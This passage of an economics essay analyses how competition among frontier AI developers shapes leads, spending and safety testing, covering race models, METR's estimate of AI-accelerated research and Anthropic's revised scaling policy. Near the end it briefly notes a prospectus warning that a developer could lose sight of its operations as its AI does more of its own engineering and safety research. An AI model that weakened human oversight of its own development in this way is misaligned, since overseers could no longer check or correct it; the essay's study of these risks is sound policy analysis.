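The largest developer can spread its training costs over the most customers. If training costs rise faster than the market grows, fewer firms can afford to compete.

In the Cournot example, three developers could each cover a training cost of $60 million a month. Suppose the cost triples to $180 million. How many can then survive depends on how much the market has grown:

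| Size of the market | Developers that can cover the cost |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 |
| Twice as large | 2 |
| 3 times as large | 3 |
| 4 times as large | 4 |

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. They cited an estimate that compute spending on frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Revenue has since grown at least that fast. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. At Anthropic, compute spending almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while revenue rose 3.6-fold.

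Rising costs have already pushed some smaller firms out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the growing cost of competing played an important part in all three. But xAI had one of the top three models 17 months after its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still reach the frontier.

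High training costs would protect a leader less if larger training runs stopped producing models that customers would pay more for, because followers could catch up without matching the leader's spending. They would protect a leader more if revenue growth slowed before growth in training costs did.

### Contracts for chips, power and data centres

A leader can also preempt rivals by buying up the chips and electricity they will need, much as a firm can preempt them with a patent. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a short version of Korinek and Vipra's argument, describes compute, private data and skilled staff as scarce assets that early leaders have locked up. These assets reinforce one another, since researchers prefer to work where compute is plentiful. Leaders can lock up funding too. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors, including the chip maker Nvidia, not to invest in its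 rivals.

Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are the largest example in its accounts. The company may have signed these contracts only to serve its own customers, but rivals still can't use the same capacity.

How long preemption works depends on how fast supply grows. Suppose a developer controls 40% of the industry's compute and buys no more. If total compute triples every year, as Amodei said it was doing, the developer's share falls to 13% after one year and 4% after two. To keep its share, it has to expand its compute as fast as the industry does, and it must pay for all of it even if demand falls.

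New supply takes time, however. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A shortage of capacity could therefore hold a rival back for years, whereas matching a competitor's model usually takes a few months.

Google and SpaceXAI both rent compute to Anthropic, although they compete with it, which suggests that preemption is not their main aim. They evidently expect to gain more from the rent than from leaving a rival short of chips. That could change if one of them came to believe the next lead would be permanent.

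### Learning from users' data

When people use a model, their requests and corrections can become training data for the next one. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data, which improves the model further. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but say user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models.

The economist Joshua Gans showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose a leader collects ten times as many conversations as its rival every year. If each doubling of data improves a model by one point, the leader is 3.3 points ahead, because ten times as much data is about 3.3 doublings. The lead stays at 3.3 points however long both firms keep collecting. If each doubling helps less than the one before, the lead shrinks, even though the leader still collects ten times as much. For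 the lead to grow, the better model would have to keep attracting a larger share of users, or each doubling would have to help more than the last.

Being early may matter more for public data. Since 2023, many websites have stopped letting AI developers collect their pages, and a study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. An established developer may already have copies of the older pages, while a newcomer has to pay for them or do without.

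Rivals that are short of data can have AI models generate training material, which uses compute to make up for the missing data. They can also distil the leader's model by training their own on its outputs, and so benefit indirectly from data they never had.

### Switching costs

A customer's own experience can tie it to a supplier even if the supplier learns nothing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) analyse this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period model with three companies. A developer sells access to its AI model, a second company (the deployer) builds a product on it, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The deployer becomes more skilled at adapting the first developer's model, which makes it cheaper to stay than to switch, even though the quality of that model never changes.

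The developer chooses its fee and how open to be, meaning how much technical information and how many tools it shares. Openness helps the deployer now, but some of what it learns from public material would also help it adapt the rival's model later. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns through use:

- If learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, shares everything and accepts that the deployer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
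- If learning is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, so that switching is harder (Defend).
- If learning is very strong, the developer charges a low fee and shares more again, though not everything (Dominate). The low fee encourages heavy use, and the experience that the deployer gains keeps it from leaving.

In the Dominate case, a low price is an investment in future sales. AI developers that cut prices in 2026 may therefore still hope for lasting profits, though pressure from rivals might have led them to make the same cuts without that hope.

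The lock-in weakens if the deployer can use its experience with another model. Xu and colleagues mention Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. A company like that has already done much of the work needed to use more than one supplier.

A supplier can keep customers more easily if they expect it to catch up quickly with rivals. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model and a rival offers to do the same work for $800,000. Switching would cost $150,000 in testing, rewritten instructions and staff time, which the lower price would recover in nine months. But if the company expects its present supplier to match the price within six months, switching would save it at most $100,000 before those costs. The rival would therefore have to offer a much larger discount to win its business.

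The evidence on how readily customers switch is mixed. Many OpenRouter users started using DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash within a week, yet Anthropic's sales kept growing when its models had reportedly lost ground to rivals. One would expect this difference if switching costs come mostly from building a model into daily work.

Over longer periods, an early lead in customers has not kept rivals out. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's technology accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales by both OpenAI and Microsoft, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. Anthropic was too small to list separately. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025. The market grew so much that Anthropic could have gained most of its sales from new customers and new uses, so its growth doesn't show that many customers left OpenAI.

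### AI that speeds up AI research

The other forces help a leader sell more or outspend its rivals, while AI that does AI research would help it make faster progress with the same money. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and argue that it could let the leading developer keep extending its lead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

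METR thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

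AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's tentative estimate was 80%, although it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica, it also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Other evidence suggests caution about the size of the effect. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that each researcher is therefore probably more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Coding is only part of research. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work that can't be sped up or skipped, even instant coding would only double their output.

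Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed this threshold, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

METR's main estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If every developer moved twice as fast, a lead would get shorter, because a rival six months of ordinary progress behind would need only three months to reach the leader's current level.

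Some of the acceleration is shared among developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress across the field on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which many developers now make. Rivals can also use the leader's published models in their own research. The feedback favours the leader only to the extent that its private models are better than any its rivals can use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

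Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn from what METR saw. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and said the aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose a leader is six months of ordinary progress ahead of its rival. With the help of AI, the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress in a year. The rival has weaker AI and makes 14.4 months, so the leader's research is 25% faster and the gap grows by 3.6 months, to 9.6. If imitation then closes half of that gap, the leader ends the year 4.8 months ahead, a smaller lead than it started with.

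What happens next depends on where the leader's extra speed comes from. If the leader gains 3.6 months on its rival every year, and imitation then closes half the gap, the lead levels off at 3.6 months. If imitation closes only a quarter of the gap, the lead levels off at 10.8 months.

A feedback loop is different, because a larger lead produces a larger gain. In the example, six months of lead produced 3.6 months of extra progress, or 0.6 months for each month of lead. If that ratio stays the same, the gap develops like this:

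| Share of the gap that imitation closes each year | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 24.6 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 37.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

A lead grows only if feedback outruns diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's knowledge to its rivals. If each month of lead adds k months of extra progress a year, and imitation closes a share c of the gap, the lead grows when:

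(1 + k) × (1 − c) > 1

When k is 0.6, the dividing line is 37.5%, and rivals currently seem to be well above it. A follower that matches the leader's best model within four to eight months is absorbing most of what the leader knew a year ago. But k would rise if AI did more of the research, and c would fall if leaders kept their best models private.

RAND's model applies the same idea to whole economies. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead feeds on itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance by any policy open to it. The model has two blocs of countries and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in how much hardware they have. Such an advantage can arise in three ways:

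- Better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI.
- Wider use of AI produces lessons that improve it, and better AI encourages wider use. This can widen the gap even though each part of the gap would shrink if left alone.
- The richer bloc spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it. A shortage of chips then protects the leader, because the follower can't afford to catch up.

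The loop between quality and use makes a lead grow if the strengths of its two links, multiplied together, exceed the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If each gap would close at 20% a year, that product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each link has a strength of 0.3, so that a 10% gap in one adds about 3 percentage points a year to the gap in the other, the product of the strengths is 0.09 and the lead grows. If each has a strength of 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

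Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the gap closed. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average at the end.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the effect of AI quality on its own growth vary from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so better AI sped up its own improvement by assumption in about five-eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases in which the gap reached 100-fold. Only about one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so simulations got that far. The model therefore supports the claim that a lasting advantage is possible without self-improving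 AI, but it also suggests that one this large would be unusual.

Leads between companies should be harder to keep than leads between blocs. Researchers can change employers more easily than countries, and rival developers often buy from the same chip makers. The model also assumes that AI can do any work a person can, and that catching up doesn't become easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that without this last assumption, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

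### Racing for a permanent prize

The possibility that a lead will be permanent can affect how much developers spend, even if they aren't certain it will be. In the earlier example, a lead that earned $4 billion a year was worth $3.6 billion if it lasted one year on average, and $40 billion if it lasted forever. Even a small chance of a permanent lead therefore adds a lot to the expected value.

Suppose four equal developers compete in the raffle-like contest described earlier, where four firms together spend three-quarters of what they think the prize is worth. The last column shows what they would earn between them if they were wrong and the lead lasted only a year on average:

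| Believed chance that the lead is permanent | Believed value of the lead | Total spending | Combined profit if the lead is temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1% | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10% | $7.3 billion | $5.5 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 50% | $21.8 billion | $16.4 billion | −$12.7 billion |

AI developers that see only about a one in 30 chance of a permanent lead would be willing to spend the whole value of a temporary lead competing for it. Their heavy losses could therefore reflect either a reasonable bet on a permanent prize or a mistake. A few years of short leads would not prove the bet wrong, since a developer that sees a 10% chance of a permanent lead expects a temporary one nine times out of ten.

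The belief can also affect who wins. Suppose two developers compete, and one thinks the lead is worth $7.3 billion while the other thinks it is worth $3.6 billion. In the same contest, the believer spends $1.6 billion and the sceptic $0.8 billion, so the believer wins two times out of three. The sceptic spends a little less than it would against another sceptic, because it is less likely to win. Over many rounds, the leading developers will tend to be those that expect the most from leading, whether or not they are right.

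If several developers believe that an AI lead will last, their spending on research makes a lasting lead less likely. More research leads developers to overtake each other more often, as in the growth models, and gives followers more methods to copy. A lasting lead is more likely if the spending drives rivals out of the market, or if it pays for AI that only the leader can use in its research.

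## What the race does to safety and release decisions

A developer that has a new model ready before its rivals can release it at once or keep testing it. If the rivals' release dates don't change, each extra month of testing shortens the developer's lead by a month, which is a quarter of a four-month lead but only a twelfth of a twelve-month lead.

Suppose the lead earns $4 billion a year, as in the earlier examples, and the model cost $1 billion to train:

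| | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if released at once | $1.33 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Earnings after a month of testing | $1.00 billion | $3.67 billion |
| Left after training cost, released at once | $0.33 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Left after training cost, with testing | $0 | $2.67 billion |
| Rise in monthly earnings that would pay for the delay | 33% | 9% |

A month of testing costs the developer $333 million in both cases, which is all of its profit with the shorter lead and about a ninth of it with the longer one. If testing took longer than the lead, a rival would release first.

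Some safety work makes a product better, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably, so it can earn back the profit lost to the delay. The last row shows the improvement required, d/(L − d), which grows quickly as the lead gets shorter.

These figures overstate the cost for a developer that keeps selling its previous model during the delay. If the old model earns half as much as the new one would, the delay costs half as much. Developers can also do some of the testing during training.

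The $333 million cost depends most on the assumption that the rival's release date stays fixed. If the rival also tested for an extra month, the developer would still lead for four months, starting a month later, and the delay would cost it about $11 million at an interest rate of 10%. A developer may therefore be willing to test for longer only if its rivals do the same.

### Racing to the Precipice

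*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

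A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. For a company, e would be lower if the runner-up could still make good money.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway (n is the number of teams). The gain and the loss balance when:

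s = μ/(e × n)

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions (a safety level of 1), but five teams choose a level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when they are more hostile to each other. They also take fewer when capability varies less, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

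| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. A team that knows it is weak sees little chance of winning with its precautions in place, so it cuts them.

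When every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader can remove the incentive to do this by setting its own safety level to the gap divided by e. If the gap is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader takes full precautions. This supports the argument that a team with a large lead can be careful without losing it, but it also implies that two teams that know they are almost equally capable will take hardly any care.

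More information can make the race safer. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and capability hardly varies, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

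### Which information makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to nearly the same model, applied to states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a higher score raises the chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

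If luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives a team little advantage, so even closely matched rivals stay careful. Public information then mostly helps, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy made this race worse, because the Americans thought they were behind. With Sputnik, public information made the race worse. The Americans learned from the Soviet launch in October 1957 that their rival was slightly ahead, and they hurried a satellite into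 orbit four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

The race between AI developers seems less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues describe. Several developers earn billions of dollars at the same time, and one that falls slightly behind keeps most of its customers. But a developer that believes the next lead will be permanent will behave as if the race were decisive.

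Both models also describe a single race, in which no firm can respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time. Each firm can hold back because it expects that speeding up would lead the other to do the same. If firms can hide their newest AI models for a while, this threat weakens, because a firm that speeds up can gain a larger lead before its rival notices.

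So knowing how close a rival is can make a firm cut corners, while being able to see that the rival has sped up helps both to hold back. Frontier developers know a lot about how close their rivals are, since anyone can test a released model. They know much less about whether a rival has sped up, because its staff may use a new model for months before the public does, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

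### What customers, courts and reputation can do

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't usually race to sell untested drugs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why AI might be different. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for most of the harm they cause.

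Customers will pay more for a safer product if they can tell that it is safer. A company that sells a dangerous one may lose its reputation, face lawsuits or attract stricter rules. Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to work on AI companies too, but less well, for four main reasons:

- Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and often the company can't either.
- Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.
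- A very large accident could cost more than the company is able to pay.
- AI may change faster than courts and regulators can respond.

Companies have the strongest incentive to prevent failures that customers see. A coding assistant that deletes files will lose business within days, and the reliability of Claude Opus 4.5 was a large part of its success. But a model that makes it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon is no less useful to its paying customers. Competition can therefore make models more reliable while companies neglect the risk of misuse.

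A company can't lose more than it is worth, which limits what it would spend to prevent a disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would not spend $10 billion to remove the risk, even though society would benefit. Insurance may not cover the damage the company can't pay for. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

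The risk of a smaller accident does give a developer reason to wait. If an accident would cost the developer $10 billion in lost sales and damages, a month of testing that costs $333 million is worth doing if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 3.3 percentage points.

Askell and colleagues note that their argument assumes a real advantage to being first. If followers do better, companies have less reason to rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can also make firms wait too long, because each would like a rival to release first and discover the dangers at its own expense. In their model, a first-mover advantage can instead make firms release too early, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Frontier developers use similar methods and copy one another, which suggests that releasing too early is the greater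 danger for them.

### Why firms may race towards something they fear

Several AI executives have spent billions of dollars developing a technology that they warn could cause a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that this can be a consistent strategy, even though it can look insincere. The paper's model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

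Suppose that winning the race is worth $100 billion to a firm, that a catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of $1 trillion, and that whoever wins has a 15% chance of causing one. A firm with no rivals would expect to gain $85 billion and lose $150 billion, so it would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm faces the same expected loss of $150 billion whether or not it competes. Competing also gives it an even chance of winning, which is worth $42.5 billion. It therefore joins the race, although both firms would prefer that neither competed.

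The example leaves out how competition affects the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Danger can also hold firms back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant 10% risk of disaster a year, the risk cancels the extra growth. If the risk is higher, both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

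Whether they do so depends on how large the risk is:

- When it is low, both firms race.
- When it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high enough, racing can't last, because a firm that is ahead would rather pause until safety research or its rival catches up, even if the rival keeps racing.

The firms in this model know the risk and agree about it, whereas real developers are uncertain and disagree. A developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if a better-informed one would stop, which leaves its rival with less to gain by stopping.

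*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It models three developers during the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three had to follow the pace that is best for them as a group, the transition would take 69 months in the model, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

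The first pair of numbers is not a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose how strongly the developers respond to the prize so that they would race at that speed. What the model adds is the comparison, and an account of where the difference comes from:

1. At racing speed, one more month of delay would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27%.
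2. Each developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and its interest rate is 0.25% a month. If these were its only reasons to hurry, it would accept a month's delay that lowered the total danger by as little as 0.75%.
3. The delay on offer lowers it by 8.3%, and the developers still refuse it. In the model, the only remaining reason is the prize for beating the others.

The prize matters less when the danger is smaller. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common pace, but if the risk at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. Both shares are lower if Gan first makes each developer bear the full danger it creates.

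In this model, raising the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety research from 5% to 25% only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, because the developers still leave too little time for the research to take effect. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the common pace, since nobody could get ahead. Schumpeter worried that instant copying would stop innovation, but here the same effect makes development safer. In practice, developers publish late and keep many findings to themselves.

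### An experiment with 338 people

Few researchers have tested this on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants play a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

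The two researchers had made two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development no less often than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' taste for risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. This effect appeared in every version of the analysis. Players tended to take more risks when they were behind, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions.

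Patterns that researchers find after their predictions fail need a new experiment to confirm them. The game also left out the central problem in the models above, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. At most, the game suggests that people in a race copy a rival's risk-taking even when they would be the ones hurt by a setback.

### What developers say about the pressure

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cites an earlier remark by Amodei that the company would lose and cease to exist if it sat on the sidelines.

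By the summer, other developers also increasingly agreed that AI might soon need to slow down, but that none of them could risk doing so alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development.

These statements are good evidence that developers feel pressure but weak evidence that anyone has cut safety. Amodei was actually claiming that Anthropic does more safety work than its rivals. Executives may also gain from describing the problem this way. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think government intervention would mainly protect the established companies and their rents. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests, less cynically, that a company may want rules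 for everyone because they would relieve it of pressure to sacrifice safety, though a company with either motive would make the same public statements.

Evidence that competition leads developers to cut safety testing would have to come from what they do before a release. One could compare the tests a developer planned with those it finished, and see whether it left more unfinished when a rival was about to launch. A shorter testing period wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because better tools can speed up the same tests.

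### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has had a clearer effect on what Anthropic promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The company might therefore have to stop while others continued.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

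Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy now lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists are similar for some dangers. For example, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry on models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons.

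Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments differ more for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse such a model. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses. It will follow the stricter recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

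This is more than evidence of pressure, because Anthropic itself says it weakened a safety commitment in response to its rivals. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that was at first rather critical of the change, found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same, so rivals can lead it to raise its standards as well as lower them. The old pledge would have mattered only if Anthropic's models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and the company now has more freedom to continue in that case.

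Anthropic took the same position in its October 2026 prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would give up for safety. That is plausible, since a prospectus is written for investors, who might not welcome a promise to give up revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in more than one country.

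Racing could also affect safety less directly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns there that it could lose sight of what is happening in its operations as Claude does more of its engineering and research, including its safety research. A developer could then become less able to check its models even if it never decides to spend less on safety.

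Economists disagree about how much Anthropic could achieve by holding back alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint helps, but much less than a rule for everyone would. Both results require rivals to believe the promise. Anthropic withdrew its pledge after less than two and a half years, before it ever had to pause, which will make a similar pledge from any developer harder to believe.

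## What governments and companies can do about the race

A promise that a developer can withdraw doesn't change what the developer would gain by hurrying. Governments, or companies acting together, can change that gain by changing how much a lead earns, how long it lasts, how many developers compete for it, or what it costs to move fast. Most proposals affect more than one of these. If a government broke up the leading developer, for example, a lead would earn less, but more developers would compete for it.

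### Competition policy and the size of the prize

*Rethinking Antitrust*, an October 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that competition regulators should mostly leave temporary profits alone. ITIF thinks regulators focus too much on prices and market shares at a single moment. It argues that where firms compete by innovating, high profits fund research, and often only a large firm can challenge another large firm. ITIF would therefore be slower to block mergers. It would investigate a firm that kept high profits and a large market share for a long time, failed to innovate and faced no threat from newcomers.

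In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) argues that governments should act sooner. He says companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft can hold back newcomers because they control computing power, data, models and distribution channels. He proposes more competition among suppliers of computing power, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open distribution channels.

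Both reports cite the inverted U. ITIF takes it to mean that innovation rises with concentration until an industry is close to monopoly, while Corrigan takes it to mean that competition helps until there is too much of it. These claims describe the same curve from opposite ends. The curve supports neither policy without evidence of which side of the peak AI developers are on, and Hashmi's results for the United States cast doubt even on its shape.

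ITIF also relies on research showing that the largest technology companies invest more in research than other firms. But in Goettler and Gordon's simulation, Intel without competition from AMD spent twice as much on research and innovated only slightly faster, and consumers were worse off. Such a monopolist would probably pass ITIF's test, because it never stops innovating. ITIF's view would also look weaker if a long price war cut AI developers' profits, and the profits investors expected later, without slowing the developers' research.

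Corrigan's main historical case is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. AT&T had also held back inventions such as the answering machine for fear of harming its own business, an example of the replacement effect. However, the settlement opened up inventions that already existed, so it doesn't show that AT&T would have paid for the same research if it had expected to lose the patents. Corrigan acknowledges that monopoly profits helped to fund the lab.

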